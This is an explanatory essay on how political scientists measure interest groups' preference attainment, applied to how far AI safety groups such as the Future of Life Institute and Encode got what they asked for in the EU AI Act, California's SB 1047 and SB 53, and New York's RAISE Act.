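# Scoring how far AI safety groups got what they asked for in AI laws

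## What preference attainment measures, and the four texts it is applied to

Political scientists who study lobbying use preference attainment to measure how closely a political outcome matches what an actor wanted, whatever caused the match. A researcher collects a group's written demands, compares them with the law that legislators adopted, and scores the agreement on each question separately. Early European studies applied the method to trade policy and to samples of EU legislation. The method also suits AI laws, because a handful of organisations have published detailed demands about them since 2021.

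The EU's AI Act is a simple case. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 left out general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks and that other firms build into their own products. In May 2022, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a paper by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI), argued against the omission. According to the extract in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), FLI wanted the law to cover such systems "by default" and their creators to share responsibility for safety with European companies. Article 53 of the final Act, as reproduced on FLI's *Article 53* page, begins "Providers of general-purpose AI models shall" and requires technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing.

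The issue here is whether the Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI, coded as yes or no. FLI wanted it to, the Commission's draft in effect did not, and the final Act does, so FLI scores 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score and those that follow for AI safety groups are illustrative and coded from the documents, since no published study appears to have scored these groups across these laws. A stricter coder might dispute the 1, because FLI wrote about systems whereas Article 53 deals with models, and because the law firm Steptoe points out that the Act leaves some general-purpose models outside its scope. If the question were whether the Act covers general-purpose AI "by default", 0.5 would be easier to defend.

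Neither number explains why the Act changed. Like FLI, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, with more than 50 other signatories, argued that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. A first partial compromise text already had an article on these systems by June 2022, when Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the article did too little.

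### Influence, access and activity

Influence is the part of an outcome that an actor caused, compared with what would have happened without it. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) similarly defines influence as a causal relation between what an actor prefers and what happens. Preference attainment compares the actor's preferences with the outcome without establishing whether the actor caused it. Measuring FLI's influence on Article 53 would require knowing what the Act would have contained if FLI had stayed out of it, which nobody can observe.

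Power can also mean control over resources or over other actors. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, prefer control over outcomes, because its effects show up in policy. They add that an outcome can be either the authorities' official position or how they carry it out. The scores for AI laws concern the official text, which can differ widely from practice, and a clause that a group wins can go unused for a long time. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that the case was based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both far older than any AI safety statute.

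Access is contact with the people who decide. Dür and De Bièvre complain that much European research has studied who gets access and avoided the harder question of influence. In California, a bill's official sponsors have access. The legislature's summary, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), lists three co-sponsors of that bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. But access guarantees little. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also had organised sponsors, and the governor vetoed it.

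Lobbying activity is easier still to count. In a newsletter, the Future of Life Institute (2021) gave its number in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions. Its first position paper on the Act, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), is dated 4 August 2021, and many more followed. Counting those papers would measure effort, and Dür warns against inferring influence from effort. In his example, farm lobbies can get their way with little visible lobbying because the Commission probably anticipates how they will react to a reform. Groups also lobby for reasons other than winning, such as to attract or keep members.

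### Dür's three methods

Influence is hard to measure partly because groups can exert it in many ways. A group can talk to officials, campaign in public, help decide who holds office, or benefit from structural power, as businesses do when governments worry about losing their investment. It can act before a proposal exists, while legislators are deciding, or once agencies are applying the law. It may also engage in counteractive lobbying, which aims to cancel out an opponent's lobbying. A group that does this well may prevent a worse outcome without moving the law towards its own position. SB 1047 is a plausible example. Tech Policy Press reports that the bill lost several provisions in August 2024 "after industry engagement". Its defenders may have saved other provisions that month, but comparing their original demands with the final text would show only the losses.

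Dür compares three methods by how well they handle these difficulties. Process tracing, which he says is the most common in EU research, reconstructs the chain of events between a group's efforts and the decision. The researcher looks at what the group wanted, what it did, whom it reached, how officials responded and whether the group was content with the result. Maria Green Cowles used the method in 1995 to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, helped bring about the Single European Act. Her evidence was the club's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The method's strength is that a researcher who knows one case closely can weigh rival explanations and ask the people involved awkward questions.

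The evidence for process tracing can be incomplete or unreliable, because documents run out, interviewees misremember or have reasons to exaggerate, and some lobbying happens behind closed doors. The method also has no standard for what counts as influential. Dür cites a study of an oil companies' forum that had opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The forum defeated the fund and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted, but the study judged it not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür reasonably disagrees. Each case also takes so much work that researchers can trace only a few, which makes it hard to generalise.

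Attributed influence is what people believe about a group's influence. Researchers measure it by surveying groups about themselves or one another, or by asking outside experts. This is comparatively simple, and a respondent's overall impression can cover every channel of influence, including hidden ones. But the surveys measure perceptions, and perceptions of lobbying are often self-serving. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that they are weak and business is powerful, while business lobbyists complain of the reverse. Experts have less at stake, but they may generalise from a few famous cases or repeat earlier findings.

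In its basic form, preference attainment measures how far the actual outcome on an issue lies from an actor's ideal point, the outcome the actor would most like. The formulas differ from study to study. Dür divided the EU's position in the Doha round of trade talks into 19 aspects and compared each with what business had asked for. Christine Mahoney asked a random sample of lobbyists in Brussels which issue they had worked on most recently, which gave her 26 issues, and coded whether each outcome reflected the preferences of the groups active on it. The method's great advantage is that any influence should be visible in the outcome even if all the lobbying was secret. A researcher can also cover many issues, so errors on individual ones may cancel out. But groups may overstate their demands for bargaining purposes, and comparing positions with outcomes doesn't show what happened in between.

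Dür expects process tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it. A strict process tracer credits a group only after documenting every link in the causal chain, so each missing document counts against the group. Someone scoring preference attainment credits the group with every match, including matches that public opinion, other lobbies or the legislators' own convictions would have produced anyway. He proposes combining methods in the hope that their errors offset each other. He concedes that this multiplies the work, and he has no general rule for cases where the methods disagree.

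The expectation about preference attainment is best read as a claim about averages, because on a single law the error can go in the opposite direction. One reason is defensive lobbying. Another, which Dür and De Bièvre raise, is that a group that asks for more than it wants may be quite satisfied with a law that looks like a defeat. A score for SB 1047 alone would also miss any influence the campaign for that bill had on the creation of SB 53. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 and then convened an expert working group, and SB 53 draws on that group's recommendations, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses explains.

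### Which organisations count as AI safety groups

For scoring, an AI safety group is an advocacy organisation whose main aim is to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The main one in Brussels is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), though it doesn't fit this definition perfectly. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) describes a broader mission, to promote the benefits of technology and reduce the associated risks, and covers regulatory sandboxes and a right of complaint as well as general-purpose systems. The emphasis on safety was clearer by the final negotiations, when *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened with warnings from AI pioneers about the threat from advanced AI.

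The main groups in California are Encode, a youth-founded advocacy organisation, the Secure AI Project, which works on state legislation, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. Encode and the Secure AI Project also backed the RAISE Act in New York, so they are the natural groups to score there.

The definition excludes many of these groups' allies. The official analysis of SB 53 lists 48 supporters, including FLI, Redwood Research and the Existential Risk Observatory, but also the California Democratic Party, an ironworkers' council and Common Sense Media. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, but its main concern is economic policy. Even for the safety organisations, being listed shows only that they wanted the bill to pass, and scoring requires a statement of what they wanted on each question.

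AI companies are not counted as AI safety groups, even when they argue for safety. They sell the systems and would have to obey the law, so their positions mix concern about risk with concern about cost, and no coder can separate the two from a letter. Their demands, and those of their trade associations, are still useful for comparison. Eight business organisations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 53. Where they and the safety groups wanted opposite things, a coder can compare how close the final text is to each side's position.

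Digital-rights groups serve as a comparison for a different reason. Their main concerns are issues such as discrimination, privacy and corporate power, but they sometimes ask for the same clause as AI safety groups. Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Uuk for FLI when they wrote their joint article. Their organisations would get the same score on the demand in that article, so the score would give no reason to credit one over the other.

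### The four texts

Three of the four texts became law. The two Californian bills and the New York act concern "frontier" models, meaning the most powerful models at a given time. The two of these that became law define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The table shows the status of each text as of late November 2026.

| Text | Proposal | Passage | Signature or veto | Regulated parties | Status |
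|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose AI models | April 2021, without this chapter | Parliament in March 2024, Council in May 2024 | Signature on 13 June 2024 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | In application since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 29 August 2024 | Veto on 29 September 2024 | Developers of powerful models, and suppliers of the computing power to train them | Never became law |
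| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 13 September 2025 | Signature on 29 September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | First signature in December 2025; final version on 27 March 2026 | Same two thresholds as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

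Each row covers more than one version of the text. According to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), the Commission's 2021 proposal set safety requirements for systems that might pose a high risk of harm. Legislators added the general-purpose chapter during the negotiations, and have since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to the AI rules. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026 and marks the Omnibus changes. A coder therefore has to choose between the 2024 and 2026 texts.

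The voting records need similar care because both bills were amended between votes. The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Tech Policy Press. The Senate passed a thinner version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025. In July its author, Scott Wiener, announced the amendments that turned it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Senate voted 29 to 8 for the final version, on 13 September according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

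SB 53 may soon change again. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the governor published an expert panel's proposals for stricter rules in November, and that legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. In New York, companies can already register on the state's portal, which opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

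The American texts are also not independent of one another. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that SB 53 mirrors New York's RAISE Act, which was then awaiting the governor's decision. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired New York's framework. Both accounts fit the dates, since New York's legislature voted before California's did and the RAISE Act took its final form afterwards. A safety group that scores well in both states may therefore have persuaded only one of them, which the other then copied.

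## What a group wants: stated positions and ideal points

Establishing what a group wanted from a law is harder than looking up what the law says, because a coder usually sees only what the group chose to publish.

*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith 2024) defines a preference as an actor's ranking of the possible outcomes on an issue. It assumes that the actor can compare any two outcomes and that its choices are consistent. The actor's ideal point is the outcome it ranks first. A stated position is what the group asked for in a dated public document. On outside audits of AI developers, for example, a group might rank mandatory audits first, voluntary audits second and no audits last, so its ideal point is mandatory audits. If its lobbyists think mandatory audits have no chance this year, they may write to the committee asking for voluntary ones, and a coder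 who has only that letter will wrongly record voluntary audits as the group's ideal point.

A group's ideal point doesn't show how it ranks the other options. Two groups that both want mandatory audits may disagree about whether voluntary ones are better than nothing. Occasionally a document reveals a second choice. In their July 2023 paper for FLI, Brakel and Uuk asked EU legislators for one broad definition of general-purpose AI systems, then offered wording for a separate definition of "foundation models" in case the legislators insisted on one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, although he thought it far too little.

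In some fields researchers can deduce preferences from interests. In trade policy, to use Dür's example, they can safely assume that exporters favour liberalisation. This method is less useful for AI safety groups. An organisation that wants to reduce catastrophic risk will probably favour stricter rules, but a coder needs documents to find out whether it prefers audits to licences and which models it wants the rules to cover.

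### Where coders find positions

The table ranks five kinds of source, most useful first, by how well they help a coder place a group on a specific clause. The order is a judgement, and someone who wanted to know a group's priorities would move interviews to the top.

| Source | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed amendments | The exact wording the group wants, clause by clause | Demands the group gave up as hopeless before drafting |
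| Letters to committees | The group's reasons, and which clauses it cares about most | Ambitions that might put the committee off |
| Consultation responses | Early views, in answers that are comparable across groups | Views on anything the officials didn't ask about |
| Interviews | Motives, expectations and second choices | Whatever the interviewee has forgotten or would rather not admit |
| Support and opposition lists | Whether the group wanted the bill to pass | Which clauses it wanted, and how strongly |

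Proposed amendments rank highest because a coder can compare them directly with the final article. Brakel and Uuk, for example, drafted a clause that would have required providers of general-purpose systems to check how their customers were using them. Interviews rank low because, as Dür warns, interviewees tend to give strategic positions, even after the events are over.

### Tallberg and colleagues on the AI Act

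Tallberg and colleagues used consultation responses for what they describe as the first systematic analysis of what non-state actors wanted from international AI regulation. From February to June 2020, a year before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission consulted the public on a White Paper that set out options for regulating AI. It received 1,216 responses. The researchers dropped 460 that didn't identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505.

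The preprint *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) sorts these respondents into four categories: 201 businesses and business associations, 109 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 85 academic institutions and 110 others. The last category includes trade unions but also public authorities, which fit poorly with the preprint's definition of a non-state actor as one without ties to government.

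The researchers measured preferences using the Commission's multiple-choice questions. Six asked how important various concerns about AI were, such as safety risks or discriminatory outcomes. Another six asked how important various mandatory requirements were, such as human oversight, record-keeping and the quality of training data. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The researchers averaged each set of six answers to give every respondent one score for how concerned it was and another for how strict it wanted regulation to be.

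All four categories wanted regulation, and business wanted it least. On strictness, the researchers estimated business at 4.18, academic institutions at 4.54, NGOs at 4.72 and the others at 4.76. Business was also the least concerned about AI, at 3.92, compared with 4.39 to 4.60 for the other categories. Technology companies seemed somewhat less worried than other businesses but wanted about as much regulation. The researchers also report that business and the rest were further apart in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. That finding is weaker because it is statistically significant for concern but not for strictness in the preprint's regression table.

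The study describes the broad camps of 2020 well, but it can't supply ideal points for AI safety groups. None of the twelve questions mentions general-purpose models. Respondents rated how important each requirement was, which mixes a group's position with its salience (how much the issue matters to the group). Most NGOs answered so close to the maximum that the scale can hardly separate a group that wanted basic record-keeping from one that wanted licences. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that it submitted feedback on the White Paper, but the main sample includes foreign organisations only if they gave an address in the EU. Even if FLI is in the sample, the published categories would merge it with consumer organisations and migrants' rights groups.

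Tallberg and colleagues mapped preferences but never compared them with the Act to measure success. The Act was still under negotiation when they wrote the preprint, where they said that the influence of non-state actors on it "remains to be determined". Someone could try to turn their data into success scores by coding the final Act on the same six requirements, but most respondents would get similar scores because their answers were so similar.

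### From a stated position to an ideal point

A coder who treats a stated position as an ideal point relies on four premises:

- The group is sincere.
- It speaks for itself.
- It is specific enough for a coder to place it on a scale.
- It spoke before the outcome was predictable.

If all four conditions hold, the document is good evidence of what the group most wanted. FLI's documents from 2022 and 2023 give reason to doubt each one.

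It is hardest to check whether a group sincerely wants what it asks for. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought its writers had probably intended it "as a conversation starter". Six months later FLI's president, Max Tegmark, came close to agreeing when he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

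People can want something without expecting to get it, however. Tegmark kept saying that a pause was necessary, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. His account of his expectations also deserves some caution, because he gave it after the labs had ignored the letter, and a campaigner whose demand has failed has a reason to say he never counted on success. The fairest reading is that FLI wanted a pause and also had a second purpose, which it achieved. A coder can therefore keep the pause as a genuine position, but a score for it will leave out most of what Tegmark considered the letter's success.

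Signing a text is weaker evidence of a group's position than writing it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several NGOs. The other signatories took no part and first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. FLI adds that not all of them fully agree with the letter and that pranksters added some names falsely. The letter is therefore evidence of FLI's position but only weak evidence of what any of its more than 31,000 signatories wanted. A missing signature is also weak evidence of opposition, because some people who refused to sign, such as Yudkowsky, thought the letter asked for too little.

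The letter is also vague. FLI asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" in the letter but "for 6 months" in the FAQ, so a coder who scores duration would have to choose between them. FLI acknowledged there that readers might not know what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a measure, but named no threshold. Brakel and Uuk's paper of July 2023 is far more precise, with draft articles and recitals that a coder can compare with the Act almost word for word.

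That paper fails on timing, though, because it came after the Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Brakel and Uuk write that they took both positions into account and that only "some tweaks" were necessary. One of their recommendations endorses a rule on when a company that adapts a general-purpose system takes on the duties of a provider. Both institutions had already proposed that rule, so a match on it should not count as a success. The clause on customer checks is a better test, because FLI was asking the legislators to add it.

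It is hard to find a statement of a group's position that is both specific and early, here and probably in most lobbying. A group can draft exact amendments only when there is a text to amend, and by then it can also see which demands have a chance. For the EU Act, the Future of Life Institute's recommendations of March 2022 are a reasonable compromise. They came after the Commission's proposal but before either the Council or the Parliament had settled its position, and they cover general-purpose systems under a separate heading.

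### The pause letter as a coding problem

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for a pause in March 2023, but did not include one in its recommendations on the AI Act four months later. There it asked for independent bodies to assess general-purpose systems and a new EU agency to coordinate enforcement. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published that September, recommended registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences that developers would get only by proving their systems safe. In 2025, FLI supported California's SB 53 and also published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

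An illustrative scale shows how much the choice of document matters. Suppose that a coder ranks rules for the most powerful models in four steps:

- 0: no duties
- 1: documentation
- 2: outside assessment before release
- 3: a temporary halt to training

Suppose also that a law stops at documentation. If the coder places FLI at outside assessment, the law is one step away on a scale three steps long, so FLI scores about 0.67. If the coder places FLI at the halt, the law is two steps away and FLI scores about 0.33. Adding a fifth point for the open-ended prohibition makes the scale four steps long and raises these scores to 0.75 and 0.5, although neither the law nor the two positions have changed.

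Placing a group at the wrong point on the scale causes an error in its score called ideal-point placement bias. Whether the error raises or lowers the score depends on the law that passes. When a law is weaker than everything the group has asked for, using the group's more modest position raises the score. If legislators had imposed a temporary halt, the same choice would have lowered FLI's score, because FLI would have appeared to get more regulation than it wanted.

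There is a good argument for leaving the pause off this scale. FLI addressed the letter to AI labs and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs didn't act quickly. The pause was also meant to be temporary, to give developers and outside experts time to agree on safety rules. The letter also lists more permanent demands, including new regulators, auditing, and liability for harm caused by AI. On this reading, a pause and an audit requirement are separate issues, and FLI wanted both.

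In his interview with Albergotti, however, Tegmark argued that safety standards would themselves cause a pause, because companies would have to wait until they could meet them. That makes the narrower demands look like a slower way to get a pause. Treating the moratorium as a separate issue still seems the better choice for the AI Act, because the coder then doesn't have to decide how many steps separate an audit from a halt. But someone must then decide whether to count an issue that FLI left out of its recommendations on the Act.

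### Sponsors who draft bills

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which often means proposing the idea to a legislator and helping to write the text. If a coder takes the sponsor's position from the bill or the sponsor's letter of support, that position will nearly match the bill's text. The sponsor then has almost complete attainment before anyone votes, and opponents' amendments can only lower its score.

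Suppose a sponsor helped write ten clauses of a bill, none of them already law, and eight survive. The sponsor scores 0.8 when its clauses are compared with the final text. Some researchers instead measure how far the outcome moved towards a group during the process, and by that standard the sponsor lost two clauses. Compared with the law before the bill, it gained eight. Only this last comparison gives any indication of what the sponsor may have achieved by getting the bill written.

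Dür points out that in the EU, groups that have shaped a directive before the Commission approves it may not need to lobby later. A sponsor's high score may therefore be accurate, since drafting a bill can be a very effective form of influence. But the coder has no independent record of what the sponsor wanted. The draft may already be a compromise with the legislator who introduced it. If so, the sponsor's real ideal point lies beyond the draft, and its attainment is lower than its score suggests.

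Another complication is that SB 53 gained its main transparency duties only in the July 2025 amendments. If a coder took the co-sponsors' position from the bill as introduced, it would not cover much of what they eventually got. If the coder took it from their support for the amended bill, it would match the law almost automatically. Policy papers that the co-sponsors published before the bill existed would be a better source, if the papers are specific enough to code.

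### Groups that ask for little

Suppose two groups both want the strictest possible rule, which is at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One asks for 1, while the other decides that only 0.5 is winnable and asks for that. If the legislature adopts 0.5, the cautious group scores 1 and the ambitious group scores 0.5, although both wanted the same thing and got the same law. The legislature might even have stopped at 0.3 without the ambitious group's pressure, in which case that group helped produce the cautious group's perfect score.

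The same bias appears even when every position is sincere. Dür notes that measuring how close positions are to outcomes puts actors with extreme preferences at a disadvantage, because it ignores how far an actor moved the result. He suggests this may explain an odd finding from applying such a method to the 1992 UN climate convention, in which the United States scored as substantially less influential than the EU or Japan and only slightly more influential than the oil-exporting countries.

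This especially affects AI safety groups, because some hold views that no legislature has come close to adopting. A group that campaigns for an international halt will score near 0 on every law in this comparison, whatever it contributes to them. Ranking two safety groups by their scores therefore requires some evidence that they set their demands in a similar way. Comparing one group's scores over time is somewhat safer, but a rising score may only mean that the group has learned to ask for less.

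### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is for the coder to use only documents published before the outcome became predictable, with the same cut-off date for every group. For the EU Act, a date just before the Council settled its position in December 2022 would include FLI's recommendations of March 2022 and exclude both the pause letter and the paper of July 2023. This removes much of the opportunity to fit demands to results, but it also excludes the most precise evidence and leaves gaps on issues that arose later. FLI wrote its 2022 recommendations before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show how its views changed once such systems were in wide use. A coder who applied the date strictly would treat any later change as tactical, even if the group had honestly changed its mind.

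Another option is to score maximal and tactical positions separately. The maximal position is the most demanding one that the group has published and not withdrawn, and the tactical position is what it asked for in the negotiation over a particular law. For FLI in 2023, these would be the pause and the July recommendations, respectively. The gap between the two scores shows how much the group trimmed its demands. But the coder has to score each group twice and decide which published demands still count. The method also favours groups that keep their ambitions private, because a group that has published only modest requests will have the same maximal and tactical position and look more successful than one that was open about what it wanted.

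Reporting a range is simpler. In the illustration with four steps, FLI's attainment would be 0.33 to 0.67, and readers could see that the choice of document accounts for the whole spread. But groups whose ranges overlap can't be ranked. If another group scored 0.5 on the same law, the coder couldn't say which did better. Using the midpoint of FLI's range wouldn't solve this, because FLI never asked for anything halfway between an outside assessment and a halt.

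## Which issues and which laws are counted

A coder who knows what a group wanted still needs a list of issues to score. An issue is one separately decided question within a law. Legislators don't supply this list, so someone has to decide how finely to divide each text, which questions to keep and which laws to include. Issue selection bias occurs when the list doesn't represent what the group was trying to achieve, which makes the score misleading even if every entry is correct.

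### How finely to divide a law

A group can win the one clause it cares about and lose the rest of a law, so a single score for the whole law would be a poor measure of the group's success. Coders need to ask narrower questions, but Dür points out that the more finely researchers divide a decision, the harder it is to find out what each group wanted on each part. For example, nearly every organisation that followed SB 53 had a view on whether it should pass, but far fewer are likely to have written about how many days a company should get to report a safety incident.

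Schneider and Baltz (2003), in *The Power of Specialization*, studied how interest groups in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom affected their governments' positions on European Commission proposals. On a plan to tax savings income, experts on the British negotiations identified five contested issues and 18 actors, including banking associations, political parties and the Bank of England. Some actors had no opinion on some of the issues. Schneider and Baltz treated them as indifferent on those issues and placed them halfway between the responsible ministry's initial position and the reversion point, which is what would apply without a new law.

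Placing silent groups at the midpoint keeps them in the data but gives them positions they never took. If existing law is at 0 and a bill is at 1, a coder would place a silent safety group at 0.5, and the group would score 0.5 whether the bill passed intact or failed. It seems better to leave the entry blank and report how many issues each score covers, although different groups' averages would then cover different sets of issues.

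The number of issues also depends on whom the researchers ask. The savings proposal produced five contested issues in the UK but three in each of the other countries. Across all 15 proposals in the study, the average was 1.8 per country. A later EU project found 112 contested issues in 70 proposals, or 1.6 each, according to LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015). Both projects counted only the questions that experts or officials identified as disputed. Finding ten issues in a single AI law would mean dividing it much more finely than these researchers did.

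Splitting an issue into smaller ones can change a group's score without adding any information. Suppose a group wants documentation, incident reports and independent audits, and a law requires only the first two. The group gets 2 of 3, or 67%. If the coder splits audits into four questions (whether they are mandatory, how often they happen, who may carry them out and whether the developer must publish the results), the group gets 2 of 6, or 33%. But a legislature that rejects audits never decides how often they should happen, so the last three questions are not separate issues in that law. Where a legislature settles the details separately, the coder can score each one and then give the whole set the weight of a single issue, so that audits count equally in both kinds of law.

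### Demands, provisions and weights

A coder can draw up the list of issues from the group's demands or from the final law's provisions, and the two lists can give very different scores. In a hypothetical case, a group makes ten demands and gets two of them, so it scores 20% on the list of demands. The law has eight provisions and the group approves of six, so it scores 75% on the list of provisions.

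Both figures are correct. The 20% measures how much of its programme the group got, while the 75% measures how much of the law it likes, which may include provisions it never requested. A list drawn only from the law also misses anything the legislators left out. If they had deleted every provision except one that the group approved of, its score would have risen to 100%.

Demands are therefore the better starting point for measuring how much a group attained, but the group controls how many there are. It can publish one broad demand for safety testing or ten detailed ones. A list drawn only from safety groups' papers also omits what opponents wanted, such as a trade association's request for an exemption that no safety group thought to oppose in advance. To compare the two sides, the coder needs to combine their demands and then look for what each side said about the other's.

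Neither figure in the example accounts for salience, or how much the group cares about each issue. Dür argues that a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues may still be quite influential if those are the ones it cares about most. Suppose the two successful demands each have a weight of 5 and the other eight each have a weight of 1. The group then attained 10 out of a total weight of 18, for a weighted score of 56%. If the weights are right, this score measures how much the group got of what mattered to it.

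The weights can also lower the score. If two of the unsuccessful demands have a weight of 5 and all the others have a weight of 1, the group scores only 2/18, or 11%. The legal record is the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because of a judgement about what the group cared about. After a law passes, a group has an incentive to tell its members that the clauses it won were the important ones. The coder should therefore base the weights on earlier evidence, such as which changes the group named as conditions for its support, and publish both the weighted and unweighted scores.

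Salience is hard to measure even with good access to experts. Schneider and Baltz used ratings from 0 to 100 for how much each proposal mattered to each actor. They found that salience had no direct effect on how much an actor gained. This doesn't make weighting unnecessary, because they used a regression to test whether groups that cared more gained more, whereas weights are meant to show which gains a group valued. The ratings also covered each proposal as a whole, so they couldn't show which clauses mattered most to a group.

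### Samples of lobbyists and proposals

Another way to list the issues is to sample them, so that neither the group nor the law's drafters choose them. Sampling answers the broader question of how often groups of a certain kind get what they want across all the issues lobbyists work on.

Mahoney (2007) interviewed 149 advocates about 47 issues in Brussels and Washington. Each of the 26 EU issues was the most recent one that a randomly chosen lobbyist had worked on, which gave lobbyists less opportunity to pick a famous victory. She found that an issue's context was a particularly important determinant of success. If so, a researcher who picks unusual issues will get unusual scores, even with careful coding.

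The method requires a good list of lobbyists, which is easier to find in Washington than in Europe. American lobbyists must register by law, whereas Dür noted in 2008 that Europe had no similar obligation. A sample from the EU's registers would also have missed organisations that worked through national governments.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues used the American register to draw a larger sample. They selected organisations from the lobbying reports, giving those that filed more reports a greater chance of selection. For each organisation, they chose a lobbyist who worked there directly, because they feared that hired lobbyists would not discuss clients' business without permission. They asked each lobbyist for the most recent federal issue that had come to them. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers followed each one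 for about four years.

The sample includes many issues that a study of famous laws would miss. Only 51 of the 98 issues reached a vote of the full House or Senate, six never had a bill, and twelve received no newspaper coverage. Some issues were very broad, such as normal trade relations with China, and most had only two sides. By that standard, SB 53 might count as a single issue, in which case the result for the whole bill would not show whether a safety group won or lost on audits.

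A random sample of lobbying still reflects who does the lobbying. Companies, trade associations and professional groups made up 74% of the organisations that named the issues, while citizen groups, which represent a cause rather than a business or profession, made up 15%. Citizen groups were 26% of the main participants that Baumgartner and colleagues identified across these issues, so they were often fighting over issues that other organisations had named. A similar sample of AI lobbying would probably score safety groups mainly on issues that companies were working on, and include few that only safety groups cared about.

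Schneider and Baltz started from proposals instead. They took 15 from a larger project's sample of about 70 Commission proposals, which dated from 1997 to 2000 and covered different policy areas and legislative procedures. Proposals had to be controversial enough to qualify, though some still caused no dispute in some of the countries studied. Experts in each country named the contested issues and the actors involved, and estimated what each actor wanted.

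Choosing only controversial proposals makes coding worthwhile, because a coder learns little from a question on which everyone agrees. But it leaves out easy wins and anything lobbyists stopped before the Commission proposed it. Schneider and Baltz, in *Specialization pays off*, describe a visible case of blocking. In 1999 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, held up an EU directive on scrapped cars, and carmakers celebrated the delay as a major success. Researchers could include this directive in their sample because the Commission had already published the proposal. If the carmakers had persuaded the Commission not to propose it, they would have won more completely, but researchers could not have sampled it.

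Dür concludes that sampling from Commission proposals underestimates the influence of interest groups. He suggests also including issues named by lobbyists, who can identify campaigns that never produced a proposal. This would catch more blocked initiatives if lobbyists are willing to discuss them.

### Demands that never reach a bill

The four texts in this comparison are well known and are not a random sample. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that political scientists have struggled to generalise about lobbying because they often study only well-publicised issues or those that reach the last stages of the policy process. All three American texts reached those stages, since each passed a legislature.

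A list of prominent laws leaves out many proposals that died early, which are successes for companies that oppose new rules and failures for groups that want them. AI safety groups mostly want new rules, so their scores on laws that passed are likely to overstate their success. Failure is common for anyone who tries to change policy. *Lobbying and policy change* covers 98 issues, and 60% of the campaigns it studied failed to change policy, according to the publisher's summary.

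In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause and for licences. None of the four texts contains either, so a coder who takes the issues from the texts will leave both out.

In the earlier example, the group got two of its ten demands. Suppose that six of the eight unmet demands never appeared in a bill. A coder who worked from the bill would see only four demands and record a score of 50% instead of 20%, because the six that legislators ignored would not be counted.

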